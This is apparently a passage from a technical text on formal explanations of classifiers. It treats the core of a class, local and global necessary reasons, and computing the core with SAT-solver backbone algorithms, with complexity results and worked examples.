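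A set of minimal sufficient reasons can account for the whole class even if it leaves some of them out. Darwiche and Hirth call such a set a "cover" and warn that covers can lead to incomplete explanations. For example, the instance with p=1, q=1 and r=1 would stay in the class if p changed to 0, because q=1 and r=1 are sufficient on their own. An explainer that omits {q=1, r=1} returns only {p=1, q=1} for this instance, which makes p look more important than it is.

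The correction does not affect the contrast with the core. The explainer that returns all the minimal sufficient reasons satisfies every axiom in the table except Coreness. An explainer that satisfies Coreness must violate Exhaustivity and either Success or Non-Triviality. It must also violate Coherence or Representativity, because together they would make all its explanations sufficient, and for many classes no subset of the core is sufficient.

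### Necessary but not sufficient

E=1 is necessary for Admit and nearly sufficient, since the classifier denies only one of the eight applicants who passed the exam.

Some cores are far from sufficient for the class. Suppose a class has only two instances, which share one literal and differ on every other feature. The shared literal is then the whole core. With 30 yes/no features, 536,870,912 instances contain this literal, but only two of them belong to the class. The explanation is still correct, because no instance without the literal can receive the class. However, a core explanation does not show how likely an instance with the core features is to receive the class.

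Only the whole core can be both necessary and sufficient, because every sufficient reason contains all the core literals. In some cases the whole core guarantees the class, as it does for the beach and for "admit" at the college with interviews.

The gap between necessary and sufficient is also why core explanations violate Coherence. Consider a classifier with two yes/no features, f and g, and three classes:

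| f | g | Class | Core of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | c1 | {f=1, g=0} |
| 0 | 1 | c2 | {f=0, g=1} |
| 0 | 0 | c3 | ∅ |
| 1 | 1 | c3 | ∅ |

The literal f=1 is necessary for c1, and g=1 is necessary for c2. The explainer that returns the smallest non-empty subsets of the core therefore returns {f=1} as an explanation of c1 and {g=1} as an explanation of c2. The instance with f=1 and g=1 contains both explanations, but its class is c3.

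A counterexample for this explainer needs at least three classes. With two classes, either one core is empty, so only one class has explanations, or a single feature determines the class and the two core literals are its opposite values. The whole-core explainer, however, violates Coherence even with two classes. At the original college, it returns {E=1} for Admit and ∅ for Deny, and both fit every applicant who passed the exam.

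Explanations that violate Coherence contradict each other only if a reader takes them as sufficient reasons. An animal with both milk and feathers would then have to be both a mammal and a bird. If the reasons are necessary, there is no contradiction, because the instance with f=1 and g=1 meets one requirement of c1 and one of c2 but fails the other requirement of each. Similarly, someone can have the degree that one job requires and the driving licence that another requires, and be hired for neither.

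## How the core differs from what is necessary for one decision

A feature value can be necessary for one admission without being core to Admit, as with Susan's good grades. Another example is an applicant who passed the exam, is applying for the first time, and has work experience but poor grades (E=1, F=1, W=1, G=0). The classifier would have denied this applicant without the work experience, but an explanation from the core includes only the exam. Researchers have defined this kind of necessity in several ways, which differ from the core and from each other.

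### Literals that one decision could not do without

Darwiche and Hirth call a literal necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason for that decision. Such a literal is locally necessary. The decision for the applicant above has only one minimal sufficient reason, {E=1, W=1}, so E=1 and W=1 are locally necessary, and F=1 and G=0 are not.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) prove in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* that one check per feature is enough to find these literals, without listing all the sufficient reasons. For each feature, we keep all the others at the instance's values and let this one vary. If the class can change, the literal is locally necessary.

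To see why, suppose that changing this feature alone cannot change the class. Then the instance's literals for the other features guarantee the class, so they contain a minimal sufficient reason without this feature's literal. Conversely, suppose some sufficient reason lacks this literal. The instance's literals for the other features include that reason, so they also guarantee the class, and changing this feature alone cannot change it.

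For a yes/no feature, the check takes one more run of the classifier. The applicant needs four.

| Feature changed | Resulting applicant | Decision | Original literal locally necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | E=0, F=1, W=1, G=0 | Deny | yes |
| F | E=1, F=0, W=1, G=0 | Admit | no |
| W | E=1, F=1, W=0, G=0 | Deny | yes |
| G | E=1, F=1, W=1, G=1 | Admit | no |

E=1 and W=1 both pass the test, but only E=1 is necessary whatever the other features are.

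In *A Logic for Binary Classifiers and their Explanations*, Liu and Lorini (2021) describe changes to one feature alone as *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". In their example, a classifier rejects Alice's loan application. It accepts people who have a job and are either male or own property. Alice has a job, but she is a woman and owns no property. Changing only her gender would get the loan accepted, so her gender is locally necessary for the rejection. It is not core to rejection, because the classifier also rejects men without jobs. The core of "reject" is empty, and the core of "accept" contains only having a job. The two cores therefore don't reveal that the classifier treats men and women differently, but changing only Alice's gender does.

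### From single decisions back to the class

Local necessity and the core are nevertheless closely connected. Let N(x) be the set of locally necessary literals of an instance x. Then

Core(c) = the intersection of N(x) over all instances x whose class is c.

If a literal is in N(x) for every instance x of the class, every instance contains it, so it is core. Conversely, changing a core literal always takes an instance out of the class, so the literal is locally necessary for every instance.

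Intersecting the instances themselves also gives the core, but N(x) is often much smaller than x. Among the seven admitted applicants, N(x) is {E=1, F=0} for the applicant who has applied before and has neither work experience nor good grades, {E=1, G=1} for Susan, {E=1, W=1} for the applicant above, and {E=1} for the other four. Any one of those four shows that only E=1 can be core to Admit.

A single instance can prove that a core is empty. For example, one applicant failed the exam and is also applying for the first time, with no work experience and poor grades. Both minimal sufficient reasons for Deny apply to this applicant, and they share no literal, so no single change would lead to admission. N(x) is therefore empty, and so is the core of Deny.

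A literal is relevant to a class if it is locally necessary for at least one instance of the class, and core if it is locally necessary for all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that a yes/no feature is redundant throughout the classifier if it is not locally necessary for any instance. Huang and colleagues give an example with four yes/no features, in which the class is 1 if at least two of the first three features are 1. The fourth feature is redundant. Each of the first three is locally necessary for some instances, but none of them is locally necessary for (1, 1, 1, 1), because any two of the three are enough.

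### Sets of literals and the choice of an outing

Amgoud and Cooper define local necessity for sets of literals. A set of an instance's literals is a "sceptical necessary reason" if the class always changes when all the literals in the set change and the rest stay the same, whatever new values the changed ones take.

The word "any" makes this stricter than the check for a single literal, which needs only one replacement value that changes the class. A yes/no feature has only one replacement value, so a literal is locally necessary exactly when it forms a local necessary reason by itself. With three values per feature, the two notions can differ. The table shows both for all nine instances of Amgoud and Cooper's classifier that chooses where to take a friend.

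| Weather | Favourite activity | Place | Locally necessary literals | Local necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | climbing | beach | hot | {hot}, {hot, climbing} |
| hot | reading | beach | hot | {hot}, {hot, reading} |
| hot | skiing | beach | hot | {hot}, {hot, skiing} |
| mild | climbing | mountain | mild, climbing | {mild}, {climbing} |
| freezing | skiing | mountain | freezing, skiing | {freezing}, {skiing} |
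| freezing | climbing | cinema | freezing, climbing | {freezing} |
| mild | skiing | cinema | mild, skiing | {mild} |
| mild | reading | cinema | mild, reading | none |
| freezing | reading | cinema | freezing, reading | none |

Seven instances, including both trips to the mountain, have local necessary reasons, whereas the core explains only the three trips to the beach. Amgoud and Cooper introduced the local notion because they considered the global one too rigid. The global notion covers the whole feature space, so a reason is much less likely to exist.

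The last row shows the effect of the word "any". If the weather were hot, the classifier would choose the beach, so "freezing" is locally necessary. But if it were mild, the classifier would still choose the cinema, so {freezing} is not a local necessary reason. Likewise, a friend who preferred skiing would go to the mountain, but one who preferred climbing would still go to the cinema. Changing both features doesn't guarantee a different place either, since mild weather and skiing also lead to the cinema.

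Amgoud and Cooper prove that every global necessary reason is also a local necessary reason for each instance of its class. More generally, any set of an instance's literals that includes a core literal is a local necessary reason, because changing the core literal alone is enough to leave the class. This is why {hot, climbing} appears in the first row, although the friend's favourite activity makes no difference on a hot day. A reader could wrongly conclude that climbing mattered. Global necessary reasons avoid this problem because each of their literals is necessary on its own.

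Sets can also express a dependence that single literals cannot. The classifier would still admit Greg if he lacked either his earlier application or his work experience, but not if he lacked both. The set {F=0, W=1} is therefore a local necessary reason for his admission, although neither literal is locally necessary. The core cannot express this dependence because each literal is tested for membership separately.

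### Features that matter for every instance

Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when exactly one of two features is on. It returns "yes" for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and "no" for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Changing either feature alone changes the class, so both literals of every instance are locally necessary.

For classifiers with yes/no features and two classes, Bassan and colleagues call a feature globally necessary if it is necessary for every instance, whatever its class. Both features here are globally necessary, yet both cores are empty because the two instances of each class have no literal in common. The first feature always matters, but which of its values leads to "yes" depends on the second.

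The example also shows that local necessity can disappear when changes are combined. Starting from (1, 0), changing either feature alone gives "no", but changing both gives (0, 1), which is "yes" again. So {f1=1} and {f2=0} are both local necessary reasons for (1, 0), but their union is not.

Core literals combine without this difficulty. Darwiche and Hirth's classifier with features X, Y and Z gives a positive decision when Z is 1 and X equals Y. When all three features are 1, all three literals are locally necessary, but only Z=1 is core. Changing X and Y together leaves the decision positive, while any set of changes that includes Z makes it negative.

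The college's exam is the reverse case, because passing it (E=1) is in the core of Admit but is not globally necessary. Every admitted applicant would be denied without E=1. But a first-time applicant who failed the exam and has neither work experience nor good grades would be denied even with a pass. Global necessity would require the exam result to matter for this applicant too, whereas the core of Admit depends only on admitted applicants.

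Counting the admitted applicants shows that the college's classifier has no globally necessary feature. For any one feature, the 16 possible applicants form eight pairs that differ only in that feature. If the feature were globally necessary, each pair would have one applicant in each class, so the classifier would admit exactly eight, but it admits seven.

A feature can have a core literal and be globally necessary only if it decides the class by itself. Suppose E=1 is core to Admit and E is globally necessary. The classifier then denies everyone with E=0, and because changing E always changes the decision, it admits everyone with E=1. Admission therefore depends only on E, the exam. Bassan and colleagues' global necessity is not a stronger version of the core, despite the shared word "global", and the two almost never apply to the same feature.

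### Must losing a necessary reason change the decision?

Amgoud and Cooper object to Darwiche and Hirth's notion of a necessary reason, which they describe as the intersection of all the sufficient reasons for a decision. This set can be empty, and removing it does not always change the decision. They conclude that a user cannot learn from it how to change the decision, so it is not a counterfactual explanation.

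Darwiche and Hirth call this intersection the "necessary property" of a decision, and reserve "necessary reason" for cases where it is also the only sufficient reason. The objection holds even in those cases. In the one-of-two example, the whole instance (1, 0) is the only sufficient reason for its class, so it is a necessary reason in their narrower sense. But changing both values gives (0, 1), which has the same class.

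Two of Darwiche and Hirth's results weaken the objection. First, with yes/no features, changing one locally necessary literal and nothing else always changes the decision, so a user who reads the set as a list of separate possible changes and makes just one of them will get a different outcome. Second, changing several features can remove one or more locally necessary literals without changing the class, but then the old and new decisions have no sufficient reason in common. The lost literals were necessary for the original justification, though not for the label. In the one-of-two example, the reason for "yes" was {f1=1, f2=0} before the change and is {f1=0, f2=1} after it.

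Darwiche and Ji build this idea into their account of necessary reasons, which are minimal sets of literals that can be altered to change the decision. They call two instances congruent if the literals they share are enough to guarantee their class. Changing all the literals in a necessary reason always gives an instance that is not congruent with the original, so it has either a different class or the same class for a different reason.

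One of their examples is an applicant with an SAT score below 1450 and a medium grade point average (GPA) who failed both the essay and the interview. The classifier rejects the applicant, and {GPA=medium, Essay=fail} is one necessary reason. If the applicant had passed the essay and had a high GPA, the classifier would have accepted them. If they had passed the essay and had a low GPA, it would still have rejected them, but on a different basis, because the low SAT score and the failed interview do not guarantee rejection by themselves.

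That difference may matter to someone checking what a decision was based on. But it doesn't help an applicant who is rejected again on other grounds, so Amgoud and Cooper's objection still holds for the applicant.

Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, offers a way to meet the objection when features have many values. His "general necessary reasons" can mention a group of values, such as "blood type A or B", and every violation of one changes the decision. He illustrates them with Lara, an overweight patient with diabetes and blood type A, whom a classifier labels "yes" for a disease. The classifier gives this label only to patients with diabetes, and then under these conditions:

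- overweight patients, with any blood type;
- patients of normal weight, with blood type A or B;
- underweight patients, with blood type A, B or AB.

Lara's ordinary necessary reasons are {diabetes} and {overweight, type A}. There are six ways to change both her weight and her blood type, and only three of them change the label. The general necessary reasons replace {overweight, type A} with two conditions, each of which Lara has to satisfy:

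- she is overweight, or has type A, B or AB;
- she is underweight or overweight, or has type A or B.

Each condition can fail in two ways, and each failure changes the label. Between them they cover exactly the three changes that work.

Amgoud and Cooper's definition also guarantees a change, but only by leaving out this connection. Some changes to Lara's weight and blood type keep the label, so {overweight, type A} is not a local necessary reason. Every local necessary reason for her label includes diabetes, and the core of "yes" is also {diabetes}. Darwiche's approach gives an answer for the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, which has no local necessary reason. The answer is that the classifier chose the cinema because the weather was not hot and the friend's favourite activity was not skiing, and changing either fact alone would have changed the choice.

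### Which other things have to stay equal

A locally necessary literal is necessary only while other features keep their values, but usually only some of those features need to stay fixed. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) separates the features that must stay the same from those that can vary by defining a "conjunctive counterfactual explanation". This consists of a minimal set of features to change, an instance that supplies their new values, and a "support", which is a set of features that keep their old values. The change of class is then guaranteed whatever values the remaining features take.

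In one example, a classifier returns 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1 or if x3 is 1, and returns 0 otherwise, so the instance (1, 0, 0) has class 0. Changing x2 to 1 gives class 1 whatever x3 is, as long as x1 stays at 1, so x1 is the support for this change. Changing x3 to 1 gives class 1 whatever x1 and x2 are, so this change needs no support.

Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sets of features to change are the same as in contrastive explanations, which are Darwiche and Ji's necessary reasons, so the definition adds no new kind of necessity. It does add the support, which separates core literals from merely local ones. For the applicant with work experience and poor grades, failing the exam leads to denial whatever the other features are, so the support is empty. Losing the work experience leads to denial only if F=1 and G=0 stay as they are, so F and G form the support.

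For yes/no features, a literal of an instance is core to its class exactly when changing it needs no support, meaning that the new value rules out the class whatever the other features are. If the new value rules out the class, every instance of the class must have the old value. Conversely, if every instance of the class has the old value, no instance with the new value can belong to the class. When a feature has more than two values, every replacement value must rule out the class, as "mild" and "freezing" both do when they replace "hot" in the beach example.

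Ignatiev and colleagues also define a "closest-world" explanation, which lists the instances of a different class that differ from the original in the fewest features. This explanation does not separate the two kinds of literal. The applicant's nearest denied neighbours are the one who failed the exam and the one without work experience, and the explanation lists both in the same way.

Supports were large in the experiments, which covered 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. For classifiers that combine many decision trees, the median number of changed features was one and the median support was seven. For small neural networks, the medians were one and 17. So in at least half of the predictions, some feature was locally necessary. The supports guarantee one particular new class, which can take more features than ruling out the old class. Even so, supports this large suggest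 that few of the changed features had core values.

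## Computing the core exactly

Intersecting all the instances of a class gives its core, but a classifier with 100 yes/no features has more than 10^30 possible instances, far too many to list. Instead, we can take each literal and search for an instance of the class that lacks it. If none exists, the literal is in the core.

A SAT solver can carry out this search. Given a logical formula, this kind of program either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. ("SAT" is short for "satisfiability".) To find out whether passing the exam is core to Admit, we give the solver the class formula for Admit and add the condition that the applicant failed:

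E and (not F, or W, or G), and not E.

No values make this true, so E=1 is core. If we add "not W" instead, the solver finds an applicant such as Susan, who got in without work experience, so W=1 is not core.

### The search algorithm

Each instance that the solver finds can rule out several literals at once. Susan lacks W=1, but she also lacks F=0, so the same answer shows that neither is core. The following algorithm makes use of this:

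1. Ask the solver for any instance of the class. Its literals are the candidates.
2. Ask for another instance of the class that lacks at least one candidate.
3. If the solver finds one, delete every candidate that the new instance lacks, and go back to step 2.
4. Stop when no candidates remain, or when the solver proves that no such instance exists. The remaining candidates are the core.

For candidates l1, ..., lk, the formula in step 2 is the class formula together with the condition "not l1 or not l2 or ... or not lk".

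The algorithm never deletes a core literal, because every instance of the class contains all the core literals. When the solver proves that no instance lacks any of the remaining candidates, those candidates are all core.

The table shows a run on Admit that starts with Greg.

| Call | What we ask for | Answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any admitted applicant | E=1, F=0, W=1, G=0 | E=1, F=0, W=1, G=0 |
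| 2 | one who lacks at least one of these | E=1, F=0, W=1, G=1 | E=1, F=0, W=1 |
| 3 | the same for the three left | E=1, F=0, W=0, G=0 | E=1, F=0 |
| 4 | the same for the two left | E=1, F=1, W=1, G=0 | E=1 |
| 5 | one who lacks E=1 | none exists | E=1 |

This is the slowest possible run, since each new applicant removes only one candidate. If the second call had returned Susan, who shares only E=1 with Greg, the third call would have been the last.

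In general, suppose there are n features and k core literals. After the first instance, the solver can find at most n − k more, because each removes at least one candidate. If any candidates remain, one more call proves that they are core. The total is at most n + 1 calls, or n if we already have an instance of the class, such as the input whose classification we want to explain.

For Deny, two solver calls can be enough. If the solver returns the two denied applicants who differ on every feature, no candidates remain. Anyone can confirm that the core is empty by running the classifier on those two applicants.

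### The core as a backbone

In SAT research, the backbone of a formula is the set of literals that are true in all its solutions. *CadiBack* (Biere, Froleyks and Wang, 2023) traces the definition to a 1997 paper by Andrew Parkes. The solutions of a class formula are the instances of the class, so when all features are yes/no, the core of a class is the backbone of its class formula.

Some facts about the core therefore have older counterparts. Marques-Silva, Janota and Lynce stated in *On Computing Backbones of Propositional Theories* (2010) that a literal belongs to a formula's backbone exactly when it occurs in all the formula's prime implicants. The prime implicants of a class formula are the minimal sufficient reasons for the class, so this matches the earlier result about the core.

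Software engineers use "core" in the same sense. *A Comparative Analysis of Backbone Algorithms for Configurable Software Systems* (Cambelo, Heradio and colleagues, 2026) studies formulas that describe the valid configurations of programs such as the Linux kernel. Each variable represents an optional component. A component is "core" if every valid configuration includes it and "dead" if none can.

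The idea of a dead component is useful for features with more than two values. A SAT solver can handle such a feature if we give each value its own yes/no variable, such as "hot", "mild" and "freezing", and require exactly one of them to be true. For the classifier that chooses where to take a friend, this encoding gives the following backbones.

| Place | Backbone of the class formula | Core |
|---|---|---|
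| beach | hot, not mild, not freezing | {hot} |
| mountain | not hot, not reading | ∅ |
| cinema | not hot | ∅ |

The positive part of the backbone is the core, and the negative part lists the values that no instance of the class has. A program that computes backbones therefore also finds the necessary conditions for the mountain, "not hot" and "not reading".

Class formulas for larger models usually contain extra variables for intermediate results, such as the output of one tree in an ensemble. These variables can also be in the backbone, but we can ignore them because the core contains only features.

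### Faster searches

Programs that compute backbones differ mainly in what they ask the solver. There are three basic strategies:

- **One at a time:** ask for a solution that lacks one particular candidate.
- **At least one missing:** ask for a solution that lacks one or more of a group of candidates, as in the algorithm above.
- **All missing:** ask for a solution that lacks every candidate in a group.

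Testing candidates one at a time requires a separate proof for each literal in the core. If each call instead asks for an instance that lacks at least one candidate, a single proof can confirm the whole core, which helps when the core is large. In the extreme case, where the class has only one instance, the first call finds it and the second proves that there is no other.

Asking for all candidates to be missing works best when the core is small or empty. For Deny, the solver would have to return the exact opposite of the first applicant, and if that applicant is also denied, the core is empty. But a class can have an empty core without containing any such pair. In the earlier "odd" class with three features, any two instances share a literal, so it takes three to show that the core is empty. When the solver proves that no solution lacks the whole group, it also reports a subset of the group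 that cannot all be missing together. If the subset has only one literal, that literal is core. (SAT researchers call such a subset an "unsatisfiable core", which is a different notion from the core of a class.)

Backbone programs can also remove candidates without calling the solver. If changing one variable's value in a solution leaves the formula true, that variable cannot be in the backbone. For a class formula without extra variables, this test is the same as the earlier check for local necessity. For Greg it leaves only E=1 as a candidate, so a single solver call then completes the search for the core of Admit. With a real classifier, we can do the same test by running the classifier, which usually takes much less computation than a solver call.

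### Measured performance

In 2010 experiments, Marques-Silva and two colleagues computed backbones for 97 formulas, some with more than 70,000 variables. Listing all the solutions worked poorly on large formulas, but testing candidates with a solver was practical. The backbones were surprisingly large, in many cases close to 90% of the variables. They later released MiniBones, a program that became the standard for comparison.

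Biere and colleagues tested their own program, CadiBack, against MiniBones on 1,798 formulas from SAT competitions, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. CadiBack computed the complete backbone for 732 formulas and MiniBones for 458. CadiBack found at least one solution for 1,573 formulas, so for 841 of them it had a first set of candidates but could not check them all in time.

Biere and colleagues also switched off parts of CadiBack to see how much each contributed:

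| Version of CadiBack | Formulas completed |
|---|---|
| standard version | 732 |
| without the check for changeable variables | 729 |
| one candidate at a time | 692 |
| without using new solutions to remove other candidates | 612 |
| one candidate at a time, with all other improvements off | 553 |

Using each solution to remove as many candidates as possible made a large difference. The check for changeable variables cut solver calls from about 2.07 million to 1.48 million but hardly affected the number of formulas completed. This suggests that a few difficult calls, not the total number of calls, usually decided whether the program finished.

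Formulas from software configuration are much easier. Cambelo and colleagues tested 2,371 of them, and one version of CadiBack computed the backbone of a Linux kernel formula with 186,059 variables in 23 seconds. A solver normally takes a formula as a list of clauses, which are literals joined by "or". When no clause has more than two literals, a fast method always exists. Typical configuration formulas come close to this, which helps explain why they are easier. Only about 2% of their clauses have more than two literals, compared with 61% in a typical competition formula.

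The best strategy also depends on the formulas. In Biere and colleagues' tests, the fastest was asking for at least one candidate in a group to be missing, with no limit on the group's size. Cambelo and colleagues found that testing one candidate at a time was fastest for formulas with up to 1,000 variables, while asking for all candidates in a group to be missing was usually fastest for larger ones. The best group size varied so much that they could not predict it from the number of variables or clauses.

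These results show that computing a backbone can be practical with well over 100,000 variables. But neither set of formulas was built to represent trained classifiers, so it is unclear from the results how large a classifier these programs could handle.

### Why the problem is hard in general

Amgoud and Cooper analyse the cost of finding global necessary reasons when the features are yes/no and the classifier is an arbitrary logical formula. They prove two results:

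- Checking whether a given set of literals is a global necessary reason is co-NP-complete.
- Finding a global necessary reason, or establishing that none exists, is NP-hard, but takes at most n calls to a SAT solver.

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary formula has a solution, and no known method does that quickly for every formula. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Here, the proof is an instance of the class that lacks one of the literals. A co-NP-complete problem is in co-NP and is at least as hard as any other problem in co-NP.

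To prove the first result, Amgoud and Cooper take any formula Ψ, add a new feature f, and define a classifier that returns 1 when "Ψ and f" is true and 0 otherwise. The set {f=0} is necessary for class 0 if every instance with f=1 has class 1. When f=1, the classifier's output depends only on Ψ, so this happens exactly when Ψ is true for all values of its variables. A fast method for checking necessary reasons could therefore also quickly check whether a formula is always true, which is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

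For a single literal, this result was already known in terms of backbones. Biere and colleagues credit Mikoláš Janota with proving, in a 2010 thesis, that deciding whether a literal is in the backbone is co-NP-complete. They also cite Philip Kilby and colleagues for showing that even approximating the backbone is intractable in general.

The second proof uses a classifier that returns 1 when "Φ or f" is true, where Φ is any list of clauses that does not mention f. Every instance with f=1 has class 1, whatever its other features are, so no literal on another feature can be core to class 1. The literal f=1 is core exactly when no instance with f=0 has class 1, which means that Φ has no solution. If Φ has a solution, the core is empty. Finding a necessary reason for class 1, or establishing that there is none, therefore determines whether Φ has a solution.

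For example, let Φ consist of four clauses on two features, p and q:

(p or q) and (p or not q) and (not p or q) and (not p or not q).

Each combination of p and q makes one clause false, so Φ has no solution. Class 1 contains just the four instances with f=1, and its core is {f=1}. If we remove the last clause, p=1, q=1 becomes a solution. Class 1 then gains a fifth instance, with f=0, and its core becomes empty.

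If Φ had 100 variables instead of two, a single solution would still empty the core, but random sampling would almost certainly miss it among the more than 10^30 combinations.

Finding a necessary reason for the class of an instance with n literals takes at most n solver calls, because every literal in such a reason is necessary on its own. We can test the literals one at a time and stop at the first core literal. The search algorithm above finds the whole core within the same limit, but each call may take a very long time.

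Local necessary reasons are much easier to check when the features are yes/no, because one run of the classifier is enough. Amgoud and Cooper prove that this check is also co-NP-complete when features have three or more values. A set of 30 literals on three-valued features can change in 2^30 ways, more than a billion, and every one has to change the class for the set to be a local necessary reason.

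### Decision trees, linear models and monotone models

The core is easy to compute for some kinds of model. Huang and colleagues prove that for several of these, including decision trees and monotone classifiers, one can quickly decide whether a feature is necessary for a single decision. The core depends on all the instances of a class, so showing that it is easy to compute requires separate arguments. The table gives the complexity of computing the core for each kind of model.

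| Model | How to compute the core of a class | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | compare the paths that lead to the class | one pass through the tree |
| Linear model with two classes | find the best score without each literal | one short calculation per feature |
| Monotone model with two classes | change each feature of the most favourable instance | one run of the model per feature |
| Compiled circuit | fix a feature at another value and see whether any instance of the class remains | one pass through the circuit per fixed value |
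| Tree ensemble or neural network | search with a solver | up to n + 1 calls, each of which can be slow |

**Decision trees.** Each instance follows one path through the tree, which ends in its class. With yes/no features, the core of a class consists of the literals that appear on every path ending in that class. If one of these paths does not test a feature, instances with either value can follow it, so neither value is core.

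A tree for the college could test the exam first, then earlier applications, work experience and grades. Its paths to Admit are {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, F=1, W=1} and {E=1, F=1, W=0, G=1}, which share only E=1. Superfluous literals such as F=1 do not affect the core. A literal on every path to a class belongs to every instance of that class, so it is core even if testing it was unnecessary.

For features with more than two values, we collect the values that each path to the class allows. A value is core if every path to the class allows only that value. If a tree tests the same feature more than once, we must first discard paths with contradictory tests, because no instance can follow them.

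**Linear models.** A linear model with two classes multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and returns "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. To test whether a literal is core for "yes", we give its feature the other value and choose the values of the other features that make the total as high as possible. If this total is below the threshold, every "yes" instance contains the literal, so it is core.

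Suppose the model returns "yes" when the score 3a + b + c is at least 4, where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. The highest possible score is 5, when all three features are 1.

| Literal | Best score without it | Can the answer still be "yes"? | Core? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a=1 | 2 | no | yes |
| b=1 | 4 | yes | no |
| c=1 | 4 | yes | no |

The literals a=0, b=0 and c=0 are not in the core, because the instance with a=1, b=1 and c=1 is classified "yes" and contains none of them. The core is therefore {a=1}.

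Changing a feature from its better value to its worse one lowers the best score by the size of its weight, so the better value is core exactly when this drop is larger than the gap between the best score and the threshold. In the example, the gap is 1, so a=1 is core because its weight is 3, but b=1 and c=1 are not because their weights are only 1.

The college's classifier also has this form. It admits an applicant when 3E + (1 − F) + W + G is at least 4. The best score is 6, so the gap is 2, and only the exam's weight, 3, is larger than that. The method also works for naive Bayes classifiers with two classes, because taking logarithms turns their products of probabilities into sums.

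With three classes, the method can fail because the instance with the largest lead over one rival class may lose to the other, so there may be no single most favourable instance to test. One can choose the scores so that the middle class wins only when some of the weights add up to an exact total. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard.

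**Monotone models.** In a monotone model, raising the value of a feature never lowers the class. The college's classifier is monotone if we count an earlier application as better than a first one. The most favourable applicant has passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience and good grades. We change each feature in turn:

- without the pass, the applicant is denied;
- as a first-time applicant, without work experience or with poor grades, the applicant still gets in.

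The core of Admit is therefore {E=1}. If the best possible applicant without a pass is denied, so is every other applicant without one. The core of the higher class consists of the locally necessary literals of the most favourable instance. To find the core of the lower class, we start from the least favourable instance and raise each feature.

If a feature has more than two values, we lower it from its highest value to the next highest. If this changes the class, every lower value does too.

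This method does not require access to the inside of the model.

If a monotone model has three classes, the method still works for the highest and lowest classes, but not for the middle one. Neither the most favourable nor the least favourable instance belongs to the middle class, so changing their features does not show which literals all inputs in that class share.

### Compiled circuits

Another approach is to convert the classifier into a form that makes such questions easy. One such form is the d-DNNF circuit, which combines literals with "and" and "or" under two restrictions. The parts joined by "and" have no features in common, and the parts joined by "or" can never be true together. A d-DNNF circuit for Admit is

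E and [not F, or (F and W), or (F and not W and G)].

To test whether a literal is core to Admit, we fix its feature at the other value and check whether the circuit can still be true. This takes one pass from the inputs to the output. An "or" can be true if at least one of its parts can. An "and" can be true if all its parts can, because the parts share no features, so their solutions can always be combined.

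If E=0, the circuit is always false, so E=1 is core to Admit. If F=1, the circuit reduces to "E and [W, or (not W and G)]", which can be true, so F=0 is not core.

The same circuit also gives the core of Deny, but with a different check. To test whether E=0 is core to Deny, we set E=1 and check whether the circuit is always true. If so, everyone who passed the exam is admitted, and E=0 is core. We can check this by counting how many of the eight applicants who passed are admitted. "Not F" covers four, "F and W" covers two, and "F and not W and G" covers one. No applicant fits more than one description, so we can add these to get seven. The eighth is denied despite passing, so E=0 is not core.

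Building the circuit is the hard part, because it can be far larger than the original formula. Cambelo and colleagues note that no one has managed to build such circuits for very large configurable systems. They also note that a circuit makes the backbone easy to compute, but knowing the backbone can make the circuit easier to build. The formula for one system, Freetz, had 67,546 variables, and a program for building circuits stopped without a result after nearly two and a half hours. After they used the backbone to simplify the formula, the same program finished in 63 seconds.

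### Tree ensembles and neural networks

Many classifiers combine a large number of decision trees and return the class that most trees vote for. Each tree is easy to analyse, but an instance gets a class only if enough trees vote for it, so the core of the whole classifier cannot be determined from the cores of the separate trees alone.

The formula "Φ or f" shows that computing the core can be as hard for a majority vote of decision trees as for arbitrary formulas. Suppose Φ has m clauses. For each clause, we build a small tree that votes "yes" if the clause is true or f=1. We then add m − 1 trees that always vote "no". A majority of the 2m − 1 trees votes "yes" only if all m clause trees do, which happens exactly when Φ is true or f=1. The core of "yes" is therefore {f=1} if Φ has no solution, and empty if it has one.

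For the earlier example with four clauses on p and q, this gives seven trees. Each of the four clause trees votes "yes" for seven of the eight instances, so each has an empty core for "yes". But the four clauses cannot all be true together, so the ensemble returns "yes" only when f=1, and its core is {f=1}.

A small neural network can compute the same function, with one unit for each clause and an output unit that is active only when all the clause units are active. Computing the core is therefore also NP-hard for neural networks.

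These results concern the worst case, and the core may be much easier to compute for a particular model. We can translate a tree ensemble into a class formula and use the search algorithm unchanged. For neural networks, specialised verification tools can replace the SAT solver.

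## When only some inputs are counted: samples and realistic inputs

An exact search for the core needs a full description of the classifier. Outsiders often have only a file of past decisions, or a service that returns a label for each input they send. They can still intersect the members of the class that they have. If D is the set of available instances, the sample core of a class c is

Core_D(c) = the intersection of all instances in D whose class is c.

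Leaving instances out of an intersection can only enlarge the result, so the sample core contains every literal of the true core (Core(c) ⊆ Core_D(c)). It may also contain false members, which are literals that some unseen instance of the class lacks. If the sample core is empty, the true core must be empty too, but a long sample core may only mean that the sample is small. For example, the sample core of a single instance is the whole instance.

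### False members

For the classifier that predicts whether a person will go hiking, Amgoud listed seven predictions:

| Vacation | Concert | Meeting | Exhibition | Hike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | no |

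All the predicted hikers are on vacation and have no meeting, and all the others have a meeting and are not on vacation. So the sample core of "hike" is {vacation, no meeting}, and that of "no hike" is {no vacation, meeting}.

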